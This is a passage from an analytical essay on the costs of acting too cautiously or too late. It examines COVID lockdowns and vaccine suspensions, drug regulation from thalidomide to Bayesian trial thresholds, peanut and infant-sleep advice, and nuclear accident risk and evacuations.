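Wood's argument challenges the claim that a mandatory lockdown was needed, but it hardly affects the claim that the government should have acted sooner. If the voluntary measures of 16 March were enough to make infections fall, introducing them on 9 March would have made infections fall sooner, and fewer people would have been infected. The 23,000 figure is already based on introducing those measures a week earlier.

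A second model suggests that locking down earlier would also have made the lockdown shorter. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* finds that acting a week earlier would have meant about 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June. The country would have needed only 35 days of full lockdown, instead of 69, to bring cases down to the same level. This model relies on confirmed cases, which Wood considers poor evidence because the rules for testing kept changing. The finding that an earlier lockdown could have been shorter is more convincing than the exact number of days, since a smaller outbreak takes less time to suppress.

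### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions that came too late could still be too strict. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the British measures saved at most 300,000 lives, or about three million years of life, at a cost of at least £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output. That is about £333,000 for each year of life, compared with the £30,000 that the National Health Service's advisers usually accept for a new drug.

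The comparison overstates the cost of the restrictions because it attributes the whole economic loss to them. Many people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants anyway, and Wood and colleagues partly concede this when they write that some of the harm would have happened under any response. If restrictions caused half the loss, the figure falls to about £167,000, which is still more than five times the usual limit. A single average is also little help in judging any particular measure, because a week of early restrictions and a fourth month of closed schools could have very different costs per year of life saved.

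Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from school closures. In 2023, Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. The loss was larger in mathematics than in reading, and larger for poorer children. In the Netherlands, where schools closed for only eight weeks and most homes had good internet access, a 2021 study found that pupils made little or no progress while learning at home. Swedish primary schools stayed open, and researchers there found no comparable loss in reading.

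The benefits of closing schools are harder to measure because governments usually imposed other restrictions at the same time. Knock and colleagues estimated that R was 0.68 midway through England's first lockdown, when schools were closed to most pupils, and 0.88 midway through the second, when they were open. Closing schools may explain part of the difference, but workplaces were also more open in the second lockdown, and a more infectious variant was spreading. Even with schools open, R stayed below 1, the threshold for epidemic growth, but it would have been an estimated 1.05 without immunity from the first wave.

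In March 2020 nobody knew how much children spread the virus, and closing schools for a few weeks was a defensible way to gain time. Keeping them closed became harder to defend as evidence accumulated that children were at low risk and were learning little at home, but many American districts kept schools at least partly closed for a year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the country's four governments had examined the effects on children seriously enough or had an exit strategy when it entered lockdown. American officials had similarly begun the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme without deciding what would make them stop it.

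### Suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021, European countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine as a precaution against side effects also withheld its protection against COVID-19. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, after reports of unusual blood clots. Within a week more than a dozen European countries had done the same, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using it, some only for older people.

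The danger turned out to be real. Later British figures suggested that between one and two people in 100,000 developed the clotting disorder after a first dose, and some of them died. The suspensions were therefore not a false alarm in the table of outcomes, but a precaution against a real danger can still do more harm than it prevents. Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the 2021 suspensions in France and Italy and estimated that they would cause many more deaths from COVID-19 than they would prevent from clots, even on pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine.

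The balance depended heavily on age. The Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge estimated what would happen over sixteen weeks if 100,000 people received the vaccine when infections were low.

| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Cases of serious harm from clots |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

On these figures, a country with other vaccines available had good reason to withhold this one from people in their twenties but very little reason to withhold it from people in their sixties. Britain never suspended the vaccine, but offered younger adults an alternative from April. Denmark stopped using it altogether, which was easier to justify because infections were low and other vaccines were on the way.

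The suspensions may also have reduced trust. In a YouGov poll in March 2021, most people in Germany, France and Spain said the AstraZeneca vaccine was unsafe. But news of the clots would have worried people even without a suspension, and a government that appeared to ignore the clots might have lost more trust. Denmark later vaccinated a very high share of its adults.

The risk of clots was similar in size to the risk of Guillain-Barré in 1976. But the American suspension was much easier to defend, because nobody was dying of swine flu that December, while COVID-19 was killing thousands of Europeans every week in March 2021.

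### Macedo and Lee's critique

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make a broader case against the restrictions in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They point out that planners before the pandemic had doubted whether closures and quarantines would work and had warned of the harm they could cause. A 2019 review by the World Health Organization found little good evidence that most such measures worked against flu. Macedo and Lee argue that governments abandoned this caution within weeks, claimed more certainty than the science supported, and treated reasonable critics as dangerous. They also find that, before vaccines became available, Democratic-led American states generally had stricter and longer restrictions than Republican-led states, but not clearly lower death rates from COVID-19.

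The comparison between states is weaker evidence than it looks. In New York and New Jersey the virus spread unseen before either state imposed restrictions in March 2020, and both had severe outbreaks that spring despite closing schools and ordering people to stay at home. Dense cities with busy airports were likely to suffer early whoever governed them. Governors imposed rules because infections were rising, so strict rules and high death rates can go together even if the rules save lives. Many people stayed at home without an order, which makes the effect of orders hard to detect. This also supports Macedo and Lee's argument, because orders achieved less if people would have kept their distance anyway.

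Defenders of the restrictions can also reply that the earlier plans were mostly about flu, and that poor evidence for a measure is not evidence that it fails. Delaying infections became far more valuable once vaccines arrived in December 2020, because people who had avoided the virus until then could get some protection before being exposed. Few experts in March 2020 expected a vaccine so soon, but even a modest chance of one was some reason to delay infections.

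Macedo and Lee have a stronger case when they say that governments failed to consider the harm lockdowns would do. The UK Inquiry reached much the same conclusion about the wider effects of lockdown, even though it thinks Britain should have locked down sooner. Ministers who consider only deaths from the disease leave out any harm from the precaution itself, as Stallones did in his table.

### Cheap early steps and large commitments

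In 1976 the American government could have made the swine flu vaccine and stored it while waiting to see whether a second outbreak occurred. A stockpile would have cost money, but it would have paralysed nobody and left the CDC's reputation largely intact. Officials instead vaccinated people without waiting for a second outbreak, so they did not learn beforehand that vaccination was unnecessary.

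Waiting was a much worse idea in March 2020, because infections were doubling every few days and a government that delayed for a week faced a far larger epidemic. In early March, the government could have introduced the least disruptive measures, such as advising people with symptoms to isolate and asking those who could work from home to do so. If the threat had then faded, it could have withdrawn them within days. Delaying them made a far more disruptive measure hard to avoid.

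A trigger agreed in advance could have helped in both cases, by holding back the injections in 1976 and bringing forward the restrictions in 2020. But a trigger works only if officials can tell when it has been reached. That would have been easy with swine flu, since a single confirmed outbreak would have been news. In 2020, Britain was testing too few people to know how many had COVID-19. Wood argues that testing random samples of the population before lockdown would have made it clearer whether the voluntary measures were working or stronger ones were needed. The Office for National Statistics began such a survey in late April 2020, a month after the lockdown started.

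## Drug approval and advice to parents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides dozens of times a year whether a company may sell a new medicine. It approved 1,355 new products between 1980 and 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. It can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by refusing or delaying a good one. Critics have accused it of both errors, sometimes in the same decade.

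### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic. It reached 46 countries, and companies advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, as *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* recounts. By then doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to severe birth defects, most visibly very short arms and legs. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* cites estimates that the drug harmed more than 10,000 children.

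The American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. A company could then start selling a new drug after sixty days unless the FDA objected. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting by asking for more data every sixty days, while Merrell's staff visited her office and phoned constantly. She had noticed that the drug sedated people but did not put animals to sleep even in huge doses, so different bodies might process it differently. In earlier research she had seen drugs affect pregnant rabbits differently from other rabbits, and scientists were beginning to realise that the placenta does not shield a fetus from everything its mother takes.

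Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she was right to delay its approval given the evidence she had. Doctors could prescribe other sedatives, so the delay did patients little harm, and even a small chance of serious injury was enough to justify it. She also used the time to ask for the data that could have settled whether the drug was safe.

Her refusal did not keep the drug out of the country. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that millions of pills went to American doctors for so-called clinical trials. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to mothers who had obtained the drug overseas.

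Senator Estes Kefauver had meanwhile been trying to pass a bill to reduce drug prices. According to *Orphans in the Market*, it had too little support until the thalidomide disaster, after which Congress removed most of the price measures and passed a version about safety and effectiveness. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. According to Global Health NOW, the proof had to come from "adequate and well controlled" studies.

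The new law only partly addressed the causes of the disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped it, and Kelsey had held it back with powers the FDA already had under a 1938 law. The 1962 law's controls on experimental drugs were more relevant, because they would have restricted Merrell's samples.

### The drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. He estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, using the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the market. After 1962, companies introduced fewer than half as many as he predicted. He used sales and prices to estimate what patients lost by not having the missing drugs. To estimate how much money the law saved patients from wasting, he checked whether drugs from before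 1962 had lost sales as doctors discovered that they did not work. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a tax of 5 to 10% on all their medicines.

Peltzman's critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in countries without such a law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not then require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that the law reduced innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought.

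His estimate of the benefits is also doubtful, because doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years. Many patients recover anyway, and the doctor credits the drug. When the FDA had experts review 3,443 products from before the law, it found 1,051 of them ineffective.

Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many drugs reached American patients years after British ones, a delay he called the "drug lag". He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol later proved to cause severe eye damage, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. Similar drugs protected the heart about as well without damaging the eyes, so Wardell was probably right that Americans were dying because of the delay. But his example also shows that a country that approves drugs later can learn from what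 happens to patients elsewhere. The delay over thalidomide protected American children in the same way.

*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article against slow ethical review of research, still cites Peltzman and Wardell as evidence that slow drug approval causes deaths. Their evidence covers the 1960s and early 1970s, and the FDA has since become much faster at reviewing drugs. The median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, and 9.9 months after another law in 2012.

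### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its maker, Merck, had designed it to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older arthritis drugs, and it did. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck said naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added the finding to the drug's label in 2002. In September 2004 a trial against a placebo found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes in the Vioxx group, and Merck withdrew the drug.

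David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham told the Senate that 30 to 40% of those affected had probably died, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. His team multiplied the extra risk found in studies by the number of people who took the drug, so the estimate would be too high if the patients in those studies were more vulnerable than most users or took higher doses.

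Approving Vioxx in 1999 may have been reasonable, but leaving it on sale with so few restrictions after 2000 is much harder to defend. Peter Jüni and colleagues later combined the trials and found that the results available by the end of 2000 already showed about twice as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with the alternatives. Most people who take a painkiller for arthritis can switch to another, so even a moderate chance that Merck's explanation was wrong justified restricting the drug while somebody ran a proper test.

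### Who notices each error

Many economists think drug regulators lean towards caution because the victims of a bad approval are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. When a patient dies waiting for a drug, the disease appears to be the cause.

Kelsey received a presidential medal for holding a drug back, and it is hard to think of an official who became famous for approving one quickly. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

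But some victims of delay are visible. People with AIDS knew they were dying and knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and in 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later. Companies, which have more money than most patients, also lobby for quick decisions. More than half of the new drugs approved between 1980 and 2022 benefited from special designations or pathways that did not require the drug to address an unmet need or improve on existing treatments.

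By one measure, the FDA's accelerated approval of cancer drugs looks lenient. *FDA Should Reassess Postmarket Trials for Cancer Drugs Approved via Accelerated Pathway* (Brennan, 2019) describes a review of 93 such approvals between 1992 and 2017, in which only a fifth of the follow-up trials found that patients lived longer. Longer survival is a demanding test, because a drug can also help by relieving symptoms. By another measure the FDA looks stricter, since it told The Cancer Letter that about 12% of its accelerated approvals for cancer had later come off the market. Julia Beaver, an FDA cancer official, thought this rate was appropriate given that good drugs reached patients years earlier, and said some people might argue that it should be higher.

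She had a point. An agency that never had to withdraw an accelerated approval would probably be rejecting many good drugs. Whether a 12% withdrawal rate is too high or too low depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which varies with the disease.

### How strict a drug trial should be

In a typical trial, some patients receive the drug and others a placebo. Even if the drug does nothing, the patients who take it may do better by luck. The FDA usually accepts a result only if a useless drug would do that well at most 2.5% of the time. The share of useless drugs among those that pass can be higher. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and the trials detect 80 of those. About 22 of the 900 useless drugs will also pass, so more than a fifth of the drugs that pass will be useless.

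In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which limit would do the least harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. If they are right, the usual limit of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

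Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier working paper with the same title, where the best limits were 27.9% and 1.2%. They rated the harm of each error on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Wrongly approving a drug exposes patients to side effects, which they rated at 0.07 per patient for every disease. Wrongly rejecting one leaves patients with the disease. To measure the disease's severity, they added the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, so a wrong rejection is about ten times as harmful as a wrong approval for pancreatic cancer and about 0.7 times as harmful for prostate cancer.

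They also counted harm during the trial, since patients may be taking a useless drug with side effects, and every extra patient delays a good drug for everyone else. They calculated that the best trial would have 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

Let d be the average test result for a drug that works, measured in standard errors. Let r be the expected harm of always rejecting drugs divided by the expected harm of always approving them. The drug should pass if its result is above

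z = d/2 − ln(r)/d.

For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10 and d is about 2.83, so z is about 0.6. Chance alone would produce a higher value about 27% of the time (27.9% before rounding). For prostate cancer, r is about 0.7 and d is about 4.34, so z is about 2.25, and chance alone would produce a higher value only 1.2% of the time.

The effect is easier to see with 1,000 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer. Half of them work, and each is tested on 1,027 patients per group. The last column counts a wrong approval as 1 and a wrong rejection as 10.

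| Limit | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13 | 96 | about 970 |
| 27.9% | 139 | 6 | about 200 |

The higher limit lets through more than ten times as many useless drugs and still does about a fifth of the harm.

Trial size explains much of the contrast between the two cancers. A larger trial separates good drugs from bad ones more clearly, so regulators can use a stricter limit without rejecting many good drugs. If a prostate cancer trial had only 1,027 patients in each group, the formula would give a best limit of about 6%, and the usual 2.5% would be too strict for both diseases.

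### The assumptions behind the best limit

The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on three assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all candidate drugs work, and they report that assuming 60% instead would raise the best limit to 51.2%. They also assume the same harm from side effects for every disease, although cancer drugs are often more toxic than most. Finally, they treat rejecting an effective drug as leaving patients with the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured them, although the effect their trials are designed to detect is quite small.

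Applying the formula to less favourable assumptions, with the trial kept at 1,027 patients per group, gives much lower limits.

| Assumption changed | Best limit for pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 30% of candidate drugs work, instead of half | 18% |
| Side effects are four times as harmful | 14% |
| An effective drug removes a tenth of the disease's burden | 8% |
| All three | 1.4% |

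Each change alone leaves the best limit well above 2.5%, but all three together bring it below. The calculation therefore does not prove that the FDA is too strict with pancreatic cancer drugs. It is better evidence that one limit cannot suit every disease, because under any one set of these assumptions, a deadlier disease justifies a higher limit.

Patients can also help decide how much weight to give each harm. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked people with heart failure what risks they would accept from an implanted device in return for longer or more active lives. For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best limit on the chance of a false positive was 3.2%, close to the usual one. It could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients.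 Several device makers helped pay for the study, and some of the researchers worked for the FDA.

In January 2026 the FDA took a step towards this approach with *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance on trials that combine new results with earlier evidence. The guidance keeps 2.5% as the usual limit for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, it also allows companies to propose a standard that minimises expected loss, taking into account how serious the disease is, whether other treatments exist, and the harm from approving a useless drug or not approving a good one.

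In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome the change but warn that companies could make a drug look better by starting from optimistic assumptions. They want companies to state their assumptions openly and reviewers to check how much those assumptions affect the result. Witold Więcek pointed out in a blog post that the guidance covers weighing the two errors in a single, very general paragraph, and he doubted that anyone could design a trial from it. The table above supports both worries, because a company could move the best limit from 1.4% to 28% by choosing its assumptions.

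### Peanuts

Doctors who advise parents also choose between possible harms, but no law makes them test their advice first. In 1998 the British government advised parents with a family history of allergy to keep peanuts away from their children until age three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. Peanut allergy could kill and was becoming more common. It seemed reasonable to assume that a child who never ate peanuts could not become allergic to them, but no trial had tested this.

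In 2008, the year the American academy withdrew the advice for lack of evidence, Gideon Lack and colleagues found the first strong hint that it was wrong. Peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among those in Israel, where babies often eat a peanut snack called Bamba. The two groups could have differed in other ways, so the researchers set up a trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP).

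The researchers recruited 640 babies between four and eleven months old who were at high risk of peanut allergy because they had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They left out babies who already reacted strongly to peanut in a skin test. Until the child was five, half of the families avoided peanuts and the other half fed the child peanut products at least three times a week. The researchers then gave the children peanut under supervision to see who was allergic.

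| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at five after eating peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mild reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All babies | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Eating peanuts prevented about one case of allergy for every seven babies, so avoiding them had been causing the allergies it was supposed to prevent. A likely explanation is that babies with eczema are exposed to traces of peanut through their broken skin, which can start an allergy, while eating peanuts leads the immune system to tolerate them. Most of the protection lasted into adolescence, even among children who later ate peanuts only when they wanted to.

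American experts began recommending in 2015 that high-risk babies be given peanut early, and widened the advice in 2017. In 2025 Stanislaw Gabryszewski and colleagues reported that, in medical records from dozens of American practices, the share of young children with a diagnosed peanut allergy had fallen from 0.79% before the new advice to 0.45% after 2017. Across all American births, that would be about 12,000 fewer cases a year. The records did not include what the children had eaten, and something else may have contributed to the fall. In Australia, the share of babies who ate peanut in their first year rose from about a fifth to more than four-fifths after similar advice. The share with a peanut allergy fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%, which could have been due to chance.

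The original advice is hard to call overcautious on the evidence available in 1998, because avoiding peanuts seemed to be very little burden on families. The experts mistakenly assumed that avoidance could do no harm. Parents followed the advice for years before anyone tested it, and a trial might have seemed more urgent if the experts had warned that the advice was a guess.

### Infant sleeping position

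From the 1940s to the 1980s, many baby books told parents to lay babies on their front to sleep. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose book sold tens of millions of copies, gave this advice from the 1950s because he thought a baby who vomited while lying on its back might choke. Hospitals also laid premature babies on their front because it helped some of them to breathe, and doctors extended the practice to healthy babies at home. As with the advice to avoid peanuts, nobody had tested this precaution.

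Putting babies to sleep on their front greatly increased the risk of cot death, the sudden and unexplained death of a baby during sleep. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues collected every study they could find that compared the sleeping positions of babies who had died and babies who had not. The combined results of the studies available by 1970 already showed that the odds of cot death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back. The studies were small, and the true figure could have been anywhere from slightly above 1 to more than 7. But parents could easily change a baby's sleeping position, and nobody had good evidence that babies on their back were choking, so even weak evidence was enough to justify changing the advice.

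Most countries did not stop advising parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts until the late 1980s or early 1990s. In England and Wales, cot deaths roughly halved within about a year of a national campaign that began in December 1991. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that a systematic review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. This assumes that doctors would have believed the review and parents would have followed the new advice, as they did twenty years later.

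Before 1970, experts were overconfident about babies' sleeping position, since they gave firm advice based on an untested theory. After 1970 the advice was also not cautious enough, because the available evidence favoured a free precaution that parents were not taking. The peanut advice looked too cautious and the sleeping advice not cautious enough, but doctors had given both to protect babies, and the harm was revealed only by comparing babies whose parents followed the advice with babies whose parents did not. The peanut comparison required a new trial that lasted about five years. Researchers had already published enough evidence on sleeping position by 1970, but the advice stayed wrong for two more decades because nobody had combined their results.

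## Nuclear power: accidents and closures

In the early 1970s, about fifty American commercial reactors were running, and none had melted its fuel. Regulators therefore couldn't count meltdowns the way researchers could count cot deaths, and had to estimate the odds of an accident from the odds of each thing that could go wrong. The nuclear industry was overconfident about safety before several accidents, but avoiding nuclear power has also killed people.

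### The Rasmussen report

In 1957 a government study found that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how regulators came to accept that figure, although nobody had the data to support it. General Electric was even more confident, putting the odds of a routine disturbance coinciding with a failure of the automatic shutdown system at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. In February 1983 automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, which used another manufacturer's reactor, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

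In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to properly calculate the odds of a reactor accident. Its leaders hoped the result would reassure the public. The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, took his team three years and cost about $4 million.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. For example, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the chance of a meltdown by this route is one in 100,000 per year. The team added up the probabilities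 of the important routes, then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate how many people would die.

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, fifty times the figure regulators were used to. It predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. With a hundred reactors running, it estimated a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so in an American city. It estimated that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

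### What the estimate left out

The regulator later asked a group of outside experts to review the report. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found the margins of error "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hundred.

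A more basic problem was that one event could disable several safety systems at once. Suppose a plant has three systems, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three, the chance of losing them all rises to about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times as high.

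In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many safety systems, and the operators kept the reactor cool partly with a pump meant for another purpose. Fire does not stand out in Rasmussen's report as an important cause of accidents. An appendix calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had only a one in 300 chance of causing a meltdown, but it treated the time at which the last four relief valves failed as random. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had failed because their shared air supply ran out.

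The report did count human error, but often had to rely on expert opinion or data from other industries. Lewis and colleagues suspected that it had missed some accidents in which staff mistakes would matter. They also thought it had probably underrated operators' ability to rescue a plant, as operators had done at Browns Ferry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* objects that plant risk assessments assume far fewer worker mistakes than plants experience, and no design faults.

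In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary, which had compared these uncertain odds with well-known ones such as the risk of a plane crash. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, an accident two months later restored the credibility of the rest of the report. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major causes of meltdowns, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not giving these causes enough attention. The presidential commission on the accident found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The operators there had made the same mistake,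 but an engineer's warning about it never reached Three Mile Island.

The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years. Leaving aside smaller accidents in some early designs, five reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 per reactor per year, which is at the pessimistic end of Rasmussen's range. The comparison is rough, because he considered only American designs. But if the chance had been one in a million, the chance of even one meltdown by now would have been only about 2%.

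### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Power fell far below the level planned for the test, and the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it. This left the reactor very unstable. At low power, more steam in the core sped up the reaction, which produced still more steam. The control rods had graphite sections at their ends, so inserting them from the top could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded.

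Soviet officials blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first largely accepted this. In 1992 the advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. They reported that engineers had seen the control rods increase power at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other plants about the problem, but many people apparently believed the conditions that would make it dangerous would never occur. The operators did not know how dangerous it was to run the reactor with so few rods inserted.

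Here, overconfidence about a known fault led to too little caution. After the accident, Soviet engineers reduced the danger in the remaining reactors of this type by changing the rods and the fuel, which they could have done earlier.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that killed about 18,000 people. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, a wave about 14 metres high flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down over the next few days.

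Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had prepared it for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government panel had warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the plant's coast. The panel estimated a chance of about 20% that one would happen somewhere along the trench within thirty years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted the forecast and asked an engineering society to study the question. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

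A parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the plant's operator, the government and the regulator. In 2015 the IAEA attributed the accident partly to a widespread belief in Japan that a nuclear accident on this scale was unthinkable.

TEPCO did not need to be sure that the forecast was right. Its engineers had expected a sea wall to cost tens of billions of yen, and the government has since put the cost of the accident at more than 20 trillion yen. A wall that cost 100 billion yen and had only a 50% chance of preventing the disaster would still have been worth building if the chance of such a tsunami during the plant's remaining life was above 1%. Raising some of the generators or making their rooms watertight would have cost much less.

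In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives of Tokyo Electric Power to pay the company about 13 trillion yen over the Fukushima disaster. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that they had not had enough reason to foresee the tsunami. A court can reasonably require stronger evidence of a risk to hold executives personally liable than a company should require to waterproof a generator room.

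### How many people the accidents killed

Three Mile Island released little radiation and probably killed nobody. At Chernobyl, the explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about thirty people within a few months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable. Estimates of all the other deaths come from models.

In 2005 and 2006, the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners estimated deaths from the Chernobyl accident among the most exposed people, then among a wider group in the contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated deaths across Europe. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, estimated them worldwide.

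| Estimate | People included | Eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| WHO and partners | About 600,000 most exposed | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO | Several million more in contaminated areas | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | Europe, up to 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
| Fairlie and Sumner | The world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

The estimates differ mainly because they treat very small doses differently. The usual assumption is that risk is proportional to dose, with about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the standard unit of radiation dose. If 500 million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, this assumption gives 25,000 deaths. Nobody could detect those deaths, because about 100 million of the same people would die of cancer anyway. If very small doses are harmless, the true number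 is zero. The United Nations committee on radiation considers such projections too uncertain to make.

At Fukushima, the same committee has found no harm to the health of local residents that it could attribute directly to radiation. The Japanese government has accepted that radiation caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. In 2012 John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected that the accident would cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100.

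### The Fukushima evacuation

More than 150,000 people left their homes after the Fukushima accident. Staff and rescuers moved hospital patients in buses without proper care, and more than forty patients from one hospital and its nursing home died during or soon after the evacuation. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied residents evacuated from five nursing homes and found that their death rate rose to about 2.7 times its previous level. The rate rose much less in homes that had planned the move and kept caring for their residents.

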